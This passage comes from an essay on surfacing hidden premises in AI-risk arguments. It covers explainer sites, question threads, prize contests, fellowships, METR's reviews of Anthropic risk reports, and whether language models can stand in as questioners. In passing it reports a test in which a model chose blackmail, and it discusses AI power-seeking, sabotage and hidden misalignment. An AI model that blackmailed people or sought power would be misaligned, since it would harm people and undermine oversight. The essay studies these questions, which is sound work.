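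Commenters added that they had never understood what Arbital was for, or hadn't been able to get in. The developer agreed that the team had probably made a mistake about openness, but thought the biggest problem was that the team never decided what users were supposed to do. The team had also considered organizing claims as a tree, with each claim branching into supporting arguments, objections and replies. This format would have been good for showing hidden premises, but the team rejected it almost immediately because such trees are hard to read and take a lot of work to maintain.

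In February 2025, the team that runs LessWrong moved Arbital's public pages to its own site, including about a quarter of a million words by Yudkowsky. The alignment pages had prerequisites but no set reading order. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* describes how the team picked about twenty pages, paid test readers to review its choices, and then arranged the pages so that someone who started at the top wouldn't miss any major prerequisite.

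Ordering pages this way shows readers what they have to understand first, but not what they have to believe. If a page about off switches lists instrumental convergence as a prerequisite, readers know to learn what the term means, but they can't tell from the listing whether the page's argument would fail if the claim were false, or which version of the claim the argument needs. Someone could read every page in order and still be unable to list the premises of the conclusion.

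### Questions and answers

AISafety.info, formerly called Stampy, starts from questions that newcomers ask. Readers can open a question, read a short answer and go on to related questions. This works well for someone who already has a specific doubt, such as why we can't just switch the machine off.

Readers have a harder time seeing how the answers depend on one another. The same premise may support a dozen answers, and a reader who doubts it has to work out which ones are affected. A premise that nobody asks about may not appear anywhere. For example, the site's answer about the off switch relies on the assumption that the machine is certain of its goal, which few newcomers would think to question.

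When the Stampy team invited comments on an early version of AI Safety Info, a reader found the way questions opened and closed confusing. In *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, the team agreed and admitted that a related question might have no obvious connection to the one above it. The team had asked reviewers to look first for errors of fact or logic, then for key information missing from the answers. It particularly wanted to hear from experts, who are well qualified to spot a false statement but may not notice a missing step.

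The site also has a chatbot. AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* explains that it searches a collection of sources for relevant passages, has a language model summarize them, and links to them so that readers can check the answer. The chatbot can respond to questions that nobody anticipated, but it sometimes makes things up, and it can't find a premise that isn't written down in its sources.

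A page that gives one standard answer leaves readers unaware of disagreements among experts, which may be a serious limit. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews with 17 safety experts in 2023 and 2024. The interviewer found that many ideas in the field exist only in people's heads and lunchtime conversations, and that experts disagreed more than an outsider might infer. Seven accepted the standard story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly disagreed with it.

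Nobody seems to have tested the four formats against one another on the same argument. But a writer can combine them, for example by introducing a list of premises with a short prose passage.

### A short argument, rewritten

Here is a typical short argument that advanced AI will seek power:

> Companies are building AI systems that pursue goals. More money, more computing power and freedom from shutdown would help with almost any goal. So advanced AI will seek power over people.

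The test from the museum example can bring out what is missing. Suppose an AI's only goal is to translate a book by Friday. Both stated premises could be true, but the AI would have little reason to seek power over anyone. The argument therefore needs goals ambitious enough to make power worth having. Or suppose the AI has an ambitious goal but also cares about people's consent. Again the stated premises could be true and the conclusion false. Repeating the test gives this version, with the unstated premises in italics:

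> Companies are building AI systems that pursue goals, *some so ambitious that power over people would help achieve them*. More money, more computing power and freedom from shutdown would help with almost any goal, *and the systems will realize this*. *Nothing else they value will hold them back, and developers will give them the chance to act.* So advanced AI will seek power over people.

The next version numbers the premises, gives the support for each and says what would follow if it were false.

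| Premise | Main support | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers will build AI systems that pursue goals. | Companies already sell agents, and Gwern explains why they are more useful than tools. | AI only gives advice. People could misuse it, but it wouldn't seek power itself. |
| 2. Some of these systems will have goals that power over people would help to achieve. | Instrumental convergence, together with demand for systems that can run large, open-ended projects. | Systems finish limited tasks and stop, like Drexler's translator. |
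| 3. Some of those systems will understand that power would help. | *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* argues that many useful tasks will need this kind of understanding. | Systems may do damage by accident, but they won't plan to gain power. |
| 4. In some of those, neither other values nor the risk of getting caught will outweigh the advantage. | In one test, a model recognized blackmail as blackmail and chose it anyway. Better training made this much rarer. | Systems see that power would help and leave it alone, as Thorstad leaves the bank alone. |
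| 5. Developers will give at least one such system a chance to seek power. | Useful systems are tempting to release, and good behavior in tests doesn't guarantee good behavior afterwards. | Developers fix these systems or keep them contained. |

The conclusion has to change as well. The short version is a prediction about advanced AI in general, but these premises support only the claim that at least one system will seek power over people. Showing that it will succeed would take further premises.

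The table also shows that the fourth premise, which the short version omits, has the weakest support. A reader who doubts this premise needs evidence about what training does to a system's values, not another reminder that power is useful for almost any goal.

The rewritten argument is several times as long as the original, and some readers won't finish it. It is also only one way to fill the gaps. A defender who expects developers to lose control of a system before they release it would replace the fifth premise.

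### What readers notice and experts miss

Studies of brochures and manuals suggest that writers are poor judges of whether something is missing, so a writer who has filled in a table like this may feel that nothing is missing even when something is.

For *Expert judgements versus reader feedback* (1996), Menno de Jong and Leo Lentz asked 15 technical writers to predict what problems readers would have with a public information brochure, then compared the predictions with comments from 30 readers. The writers predicted only a small proportion of the readers' problems and named many that no reader had mentioned. Lentz and De Jong got a similar result in *The evaluation of text quality* (1997) with a government brochure about alcohol, this time including experts on the subject and the audience. On average, the experts predicted less than 15% of the readers' problems.

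The experts didn't agree with one another either. According to *De voorspellende kracht van het CCC-model*, a 2003 Dutch study by Elling and Lentz, more than 70% of each expert's predictions in the 1997 study matched nobody else's. Elling and Lentz tried to improve on this by training ten advanced students and graduates in communication to use a 15-point checklist on a tax brochure for young people starting their first job. Of the 124 problems this group predicted, 103 were each predicted by only one person. Together, the ten evaluators predicted 16 of the 130 problems that one set of readers had reported, and 39 of the 206 that another set had reported.

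Experts do better on serious problems. In the 1997 study, groups of ten experts together found 60% to 70% of the problems that mattered most. Some other studies report success rates of 63% to 100%, but those rates are hard to compare with these. One study counted a prediction as correct if the expert had underlined the right passage, even if the expert expected a different problem there. Several also pooled everyone's predictions, and a group always finds more than its average member.

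Writers can learn to better anticipate what will confuse readers. Schriver (1994), in *What Can Document Designers Learn from Usability Testing?*, describes a study she first published in 1992, with 117 students in ten writing classes. Five classes had ten lessons based on badly written computer instructions. These students first marked what they thought would confuse a beginner. Then they read a transcript of a real beginner thinking aloud while reading the same instructions, and looked for problems they had missed. In one transcript, the beginner reads that certain features are turned off and, not knowing what they are, wonders whether to turn them off. The teachers gave no feedback during the lessons. The other five classes practiced the usual methods, such as role-playing and criticizing one another's drafts.

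Before and after the lessons, Schriver asked all the students to predict what first-year college students would find difficult in short science articles from *Time* and *Newsweek*. She checked their predictions against the comments of 30 first-year students who had read the articles aloud. The classes that had studied transcripts made 62% more correct predictions than before, while the others didn't improve. The students who had studied transcripts also got better at telling real problems from imaginary ones, so they hadn't simply learned to complain about everything.

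The largest change was in the number of omissions the students pointed out, which rose from 0.84 to 3.76 per text, compared with a rise from 0.65 to 0.96 in the other classes. The number of problems they found in what the texts did include hardly changed. These figures are estimates from a sample of the students' comments, and the article prints the same pair of final figures for a different measure, so one of its tables may contain an error. But the difference between the groups was large, and the students had learned from computer manuals to notice gaps in science writing.

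Writers should ask for comments while people read. *Reading aloud and the delay of feedback* compares three ways of collecting comments and finds that thinking aloud best reveals comprehension problems, apparently in part because readers report fewer problems when they have to wait. De Jong also found that brochures can become significantly more effective when they are revised in response to readers' comments.

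The participants in these studies weren't reading arguments about AI, and missing premises are harder to notice than missing instructions. A beginner who can't find the right command knows that something is wrong, but a reader who shares the writer's hidden premise may find everything clear and not notice the gap.

A writer should also ask readers to restate the argument in their own words and say which step they doubt most. If they can't restate it, the explanation has probably failed. If they add a premise that wasn't in the text, the writer should check whether the argument needs it and whether it is true. If they name a step and explain their doubt, the writer knows what to defend. If they accept every step but still reject the conclusion, a premise may be missing, or they may distrust long arguments in general, as many of the skeptical forecasters did. Readers won't notice a false premise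 that they and the writer both take for granted, so it is worth trying the explanation on people with different backgrounds.

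## How to find outside questioners and use what they ask

People worried about AI have tried at least four ways to find readers from different backgrounds to test their explanations on. They have opened online threads to beginners, offered prizes for criticism, paid philosophers to study the subject, and invited evaluators to review documents.

| Channel | Who took part | Cost | What it changed |
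|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly question threads, 2022–23 | Anyone, from beginners to academics in other fields | Volunteers' time | Supplied questions and answers for AISafety.info |
| Contest for criticism of effective altruism, 2022 | 341 entries, 31 winners | $120,000 in prizes | Hard to trace |
| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | 135 entries, 6 winners | $225,000 in prizes | The judges' views, but not by much |
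| Center for AI Safety fellowship, 2023 | Philosophers | Several months of funded research each | Started a public dispute over coherence theorems |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, 2025–26 | Professional evaluators | Evaluators' time and access to confidential material | Put disagreements on record as Anthropic revised its reports |

The last column is the least certain, because organizers rarely recorded what insiders believed before and after.

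### Threads where any question is welcome

The volunteers behind AISafety.info ran monthly threads on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. They told people they could ask questions without any background and without searching for an answer first. People could even ask questions they thought they could answer themselves, to see what others would say.

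In one thread, someone asked why alignment researchers talk about human values but not those of other animals. The first answer was that the hard part is aligning AI with any values at all, so it makes little difference whose they are. The asker had heard this several times and wanted to know why people believed it. Billions of people want conflicting things, and many would use an obedient AI to hurt someone else.

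One participant said he thought people in the field sincerely believed the claim, but most believed it because the community had agreed to assume it. The assumption also kept them from arguing about politics. Another called this unfair, saying that researchers had defended the claim at length and that it followed easily for anyone who understood the literature. The asker replied that he knew the literature moderately well and disagreed with some of its assumptions.

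A third participant argued that a single person already has many conflicting wants, so an AI that serves one person well has to solve most of the problems of serving many. The asker guessed that this participant expected alignment with one person to solve more than half of the whole problem, and put his own estimate below 20%. They didn't resolve the disagreement, but they had stated a premise that usually goes unstated and knew roughly how far apart they were.

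The asker got the stock answer first, so persistence seems to have mattered as much as naivety here. The same thing happened in a later thread, where someone asked how an AI could kill everyone. Some participants said they had ideas but wouldn't publish them in case somebody used them. When one mentioned nanobots (microscopic robots), a computational physicist objected that designing them would take a great many experiments, not just calculation.

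The discussion became irritable, but it exposed a premise about how much experimental work a superintelligence could avoid. One defender reasoned that if human scientists needed 50 years to build nanobots, an AI working a hundred times faster would need six months. He said it would matter a great deal to him if the main obstacle were the time and money that experiments require. The physicist was more like the Cumbrian farmers than a novice, because he could say which premise was doubtful and why.

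Threads can also bring in questions from people who would never post in them. One participant passed on doubts from a couple of professors and a doctoral student in AI, including how a model could notice that its training had ended if it had no memory of earlier inputs. Someone answered that a model can learn what training inputs look like, much as it learns to recognize anything else, and that developers may tell it.

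### Prize contests

Contests attract people who are willing to write a whole essay. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 in the 2022 contest for a review of Ajeya Cotra's report on when advanced AI might arrive. Cotra had used evolution to put an upper limit on how much computing power it would take to find a suitable design by search. Lin pointed out that the limit holds only if researchers can specify a set of designs that contains a suitable one and is small enough to search efficiently, which nobody knows how to do. The judges liked Lin's openness about her confusion but wished she had said what people should believe in the meantime.

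Open Philanthropy's contest the next year paid about $1,700 per entry, almost five times the earlier contest's $350. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) explained that the judges didn't endorse everything in the winning essays and had sometimes rewarded an essay for arguing clearly for a conclusion they rejected, since a clear argument is easier to answer. When a reader asked what the contest had changed, Schukraft replied that the winners had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton".

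The contest may still have succeeded, because an essay can expose a gap without changing the judges' overall estimates if they have other reasons for them. But readers couldn't tell whether this had happened. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complained that nobody outside the panel knew which points the judges had found useful and which they had rejected, so almost no one would know what to do with the results. Judges could fix this with little effort by naming the premise each winning essay attacked and saying what they now thought of that premise.

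Contests also tend to pay for criticism but not for replies to it. One of the two essays that won first prize argued from interest rates that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. Mowshowitz had written a rebuttal of that essay, but it hadn't occurred to him to enter it. The 2022 organizers did better in one case, giving $1,000 to someone who hadn't entered the contest but had written a strong comment on Thorstad's entry.

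Replies to critics matter because critics have hidden premises too. Alex Bates won prizes in both contests, the first for rebuilding GiveWell's model of how much good charities do per dollar, and the second for an essay that combined many people's probabilities for each step toward an AI catastrophe. The forecaster Jaime Sevilla objected that the essay treated each person's answers for different steps as independent. Someone who is pessimistic about one step is usually pessimistic about the others, so mixing different people's answers across steps makes the catastrophe look less likely than the forecasters think it is.

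### Fellowships for philosophers

A fellowship gets more time from fewer people than a question thread does. During the Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship in 2023, Thornley worked out what was wrong with the usual claims about coherence theorems. That work took technical training and a long search through the literature, so a question thread probably would not have produced it.

We can't tell from one success how often fellowships find such errors. Fellows also spend their first weeks reading the field's standard arguments, and can pick up its assumptions along with its vocabulary. In the first week, organizers could ask them to list every step they doubt, before they learn which doubts insiders consider settled. At the end of the fellowship, each fellow could go back over the list and say which doubts an argument resolved and which just faded.

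### Invited review

In an invited review, a company asks evaluators to find fault with a document it gives them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was an early example. The evaluators read internal documents, interviewed staff and got written answers to their questions, so they could ask about premises that an ordinary reader has to guess at. Later reviews also show how a document changed. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, about three weeks apart, and described how its review differed between them.

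Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. It divided its case into eight numbered claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that hidden severe misalignment was unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put much less weight on safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

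A reader who simply agrees with a conclusion will miss this useful kind of finding. Risk that is low because training has given the models good values might stay low as they improve, but if it is low because they can't do much harm yet, each more capable model needs a new argument. Numbering the claims made it easier for the reviewers to say which ones they were relying on.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither. METR had much more access for two reviews it published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In METR's *Independent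 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers.

So although the evaluators could ask better questions, their readers could verify less of what they reported. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, considers this a serious drawback. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that scientists outside the companies would bring a fresh perspective and different incentives, because a catastrophe would hurt them but they would gain much less than the companies from moving fast. They can't contribute much while the companies hold nearly all the evidence.

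Evaluators may also be too close to the people they review. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it shares a building with some of them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, about the February 2026 report, still found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. But honest, critical evaluators can share assumptions with the people they review, so a company shouldn't rely on them alone to find hidden premises.

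### How many people to ask

Suppose each reader has a probability *p* of noticing a particular gap. If readers notice things independently, the chance that all *n* of them miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table gives the number of readers needed.

| Chance that one reader notices the gap | Readers for at least a 50% chance of finding it | Readers for at least a 90% chance |
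|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 |
| 30% | 2 | 7 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 |
| 3% | 23 | 76 |

A handful of readers will therefore find most of the obvious gaps, but finding the subtle ones takes many more. Nobody knows *p* for hidden premises in alignment arguments. In the Dutch study of a tax brochure, 83% of the predicted problems were raised by only one evaluator, which suggests that *p* may be low for problems in texts generally. If every problem were equally easy to notice, each of the ten evaluators would have had about a 4% chance of noticing any given one, and a 90% chance of finding it would take nearly 60 people. That number is probably too high, since many of the predicted problems were imaginary and two people seldom imagine the same one.

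A writer can also measure *p* directly by taking a draft that states its premises, deleting a few, and counting how many each reader asks about. If ten readers each see a draft with five premises deleted, and they notice a missing premise 10 times out of a possible 50, *p* is about 0.2. Premises the writer never thought of are probably harder to notice than deleted ones, so the true figure will be lower. The writer should tell readers afterwards what was deleted.

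The formula assumes that readers are independent, which is often its weakest assumption. At *p* = 0.1, 22 independent readers give a 90% chance of finding a gap. If half of them share the hidden assumption and can't see it, the chance falls to 69%. If all of them share it, the chance is zero however many the writer recruits. This is why Longino wants critics with different background assumptions, and it favors asking a few people from each of several fields. Jeppesen and Lakhani's contests also give some support for looking far from the problem's own field.

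### How many gaps remain

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second catch. A writer can do something similar with two groups of readers who don't talk to each other.

Suppose the first group finds 12 gaps and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second group found 6 of the first group's 12, or half. If it also found half of all the gaps, the total is twice its 10, or 20. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 12 × 10 ÷ 6. Together the groups found 16 different gaps, so about 4 remain.

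This estimate is too low when some gaps are easier to see than others. Both groups find the easy ones, which makes their lists overlap and gives the impression that they have found nearly everything. Imagine an argument with 40 gaps, 10 easy and 30 hard:

| | Easy gaps | Hard gaps | All gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually present | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Found by the first group | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Found by the second group | 7 | 3 | 10 |
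| Found by both, on average | 5.6 | 0.4 | 6 |

The writer sees only the last column from the second row down, with the same 12, 10 and 6 as before, and again concludes that there are 20 gaps, 4 of them still unfound. In fact 24 remain unfound, and almost all of them are hard gaps, which insiders are also most likely to have missed.

Two groups that have read the same critics will also share more gaps, which makes the estimate too low. Groups that look for different things, such as philosophers and economists, may share very few and make it too high. Luck also matters with such small numbers. If the overlap had been 5 instead of 6, the estimate would have been 24 gaps in total, with 7 unfound. A writer can use the method to learn that many gaps remain, but shouldn't use a low estimate to show that few do.

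### Can a language model ask instead?

Language models can cheaply produce as many questions as anyone wants, and nobody has to feel embarrassed for asking them. In 2025 Blanca Calvo Figueras and Rodrigo Agerri built a benchmark for this ability, with about 5,000 questions that people had rated. A question counts as useful if its answer could challenge one of the arguments in a text. The 11 models they tested had difficulty with the task, but models have improved so much since then that the scores are a poor guide to what they can do in late 2026. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a question would reveal anything to the person who made the argument.

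Playing a newcomer is a different task, and models may be bad at it because of something like the curse of knowledge. Alejandro Lopez-Lira and colleagues reported in 2025 that models had memorized past economic figures and still used them when told to forecast as if the later data were unavailable. A model has also been trained on a great deal of alignment writing, including the standard replies, so its version of a newcomer is closer to an insider's imitation of one. Its questions will tend to be ones that newcomers have already asked in print.

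Models may also be too good at making sense of things. They filled the gaps in the podcast arguments that Koçak and colleagues studied, where a confused human reader would have stopped and asked. That confusion is useful to a writer looking for gaps.

Running one model a hundred times doesn't give a hundred independent readers either, because every run shares the same training. Using models from several companies helps somewhat, though they learned from much of the same text.

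Models are more promising as assistants to insiders. A writer can ask one to list every premise an argument needs, then to look for a case in which the stated premises are true and the conclusion is false, as in the museum example. People can check each suggestion, fix the gaps the model finds, and save human newcomers for the improved draft. The same reasoning applies when a model reviews an argument about itself. Anthropic's August report included Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude's approval is weak evidence when the question is whether to trust models like Claude, but anyone can examine its objections on their merits.

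### How to sort the questions

A team that collects a hundred questions needs to know which ones reveal a gap in the argument, which reveal a gap in the explanation, and which show only that the asker hasn't read something. Insiders will be tempted to put nearly everything in the last group, because the answer seems obvious to them. The following procedure makes that harder:

1. Record the question in the asker's own words, along with what the asker had read. Do this before anyone answers.
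2. Find the step the question is about. If it isn't clear, ask the asker which sentence they doubt.
3. Write down the premise that would answer the question, and use the test from the museum example to check whether the argument needs it. If it doesn't, set the question aside for this argument.
4. Check whether the text states and defends the premise, or says where to find a defense.
5. If it doesn't, ask an insider to defend the premise in one paragraph, without links. Show the paragraph to the asker and to someone else from outside the field.

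| Result | Where the gap is | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The text defends the premise or points to a defense | The asker's knowledge | Answer the question, and move the passage if several readers miss it |
| The text doesn't, but the insider's paragraph holds up | The explanation | Put the paragraph in the text |
| Nobody can write a paragraph that holds up | The argument | Weaken the conclusion, or state the premise as an open question |

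The professors' question about how a model could notice the end of training has a two-sentence answer. Either they overlooked that answer in the paper they were discussing, or the paper's explanation has a gap and the answer should be added.

The question about aligning AI with many people shows why the third step matters. The premise was that aligning AI with one person is most of the work. The argument that misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe doesn't depend on this premise, since an AI that serves nobody could still be dangerous. But the argument that solving the technical problem would make AI safe for humanity does depend on it, or on something like it. That second argument has a gap, because a reader could accept the insiders' sensible reasons and still put the figure at either 50% or 20%. The same question can therefore belong in different groups, depending on which conclusion someone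 is defending.

Two people should sort the questions separately, and at least one of them should not have written the text. Where they disagree, the insider has probably relied on something the other person couldn't find in the text.

### What usually goes wrong

The people who ran the question threads suggested linking to a standard answer as an easy way to help, and improving that answer if possible. Busy people are likely to post the link and skip the improvement. Someone who posts only a link assumes, without checking, that the gap is in the asker's knowledge. The asker also has to search a long page for the one sentence that bears on their doubt. It is better to answer the specific doubt in a sentence or two, add the link, and ask whether that resolved it. If it didn't, the asker's reply may show where the standard answer falls short.

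Essay prizes reward people who already write well and know what the judges have read, so a novice with one good question has nothing to enter. Organizers could instead pay for each question that leads to a change in the text. The $120,000 from the 2022 contest would have paid for 240 such questions at $500 each, though someone would have to judge which changes were worth the money.

Berry's "smart ignoramus" becomes less ignorant with every meeting, and someone who has read one draft of an argument will fill in its missing steps when reading the next. A team with 21 newcomers and three drafts should therefore show each draft to a different seven. Each group then has about a 92% chance of catching a gap that 30% of readers would notice, including one introduced by a revision. Showing the first draft to all 21 would expose more of its subtle gaps but leave no fresh readers for the later drafts.

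Most questions will be repeats. If each reader has a 30% chance of finding a gap (*p* = 0.3), there is only an 8% chance that seven readers all miss it, so later questions about it will almost always be repeats. The team should still count them, because they show how many readers get stuck at the same point. If people keep asking a question after reading the published answer, the answer hasn't resolved it.

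Somebody also has to read each repeated question closely before merging it with the others. Someone who asks "Who would switch it off?" may share Hadfield's doubt about the people in charge of the switch. A hurried volunteer would take this for the usual question about the off switch and reply that a machine with goals will resist, which doesn't address that doubt.
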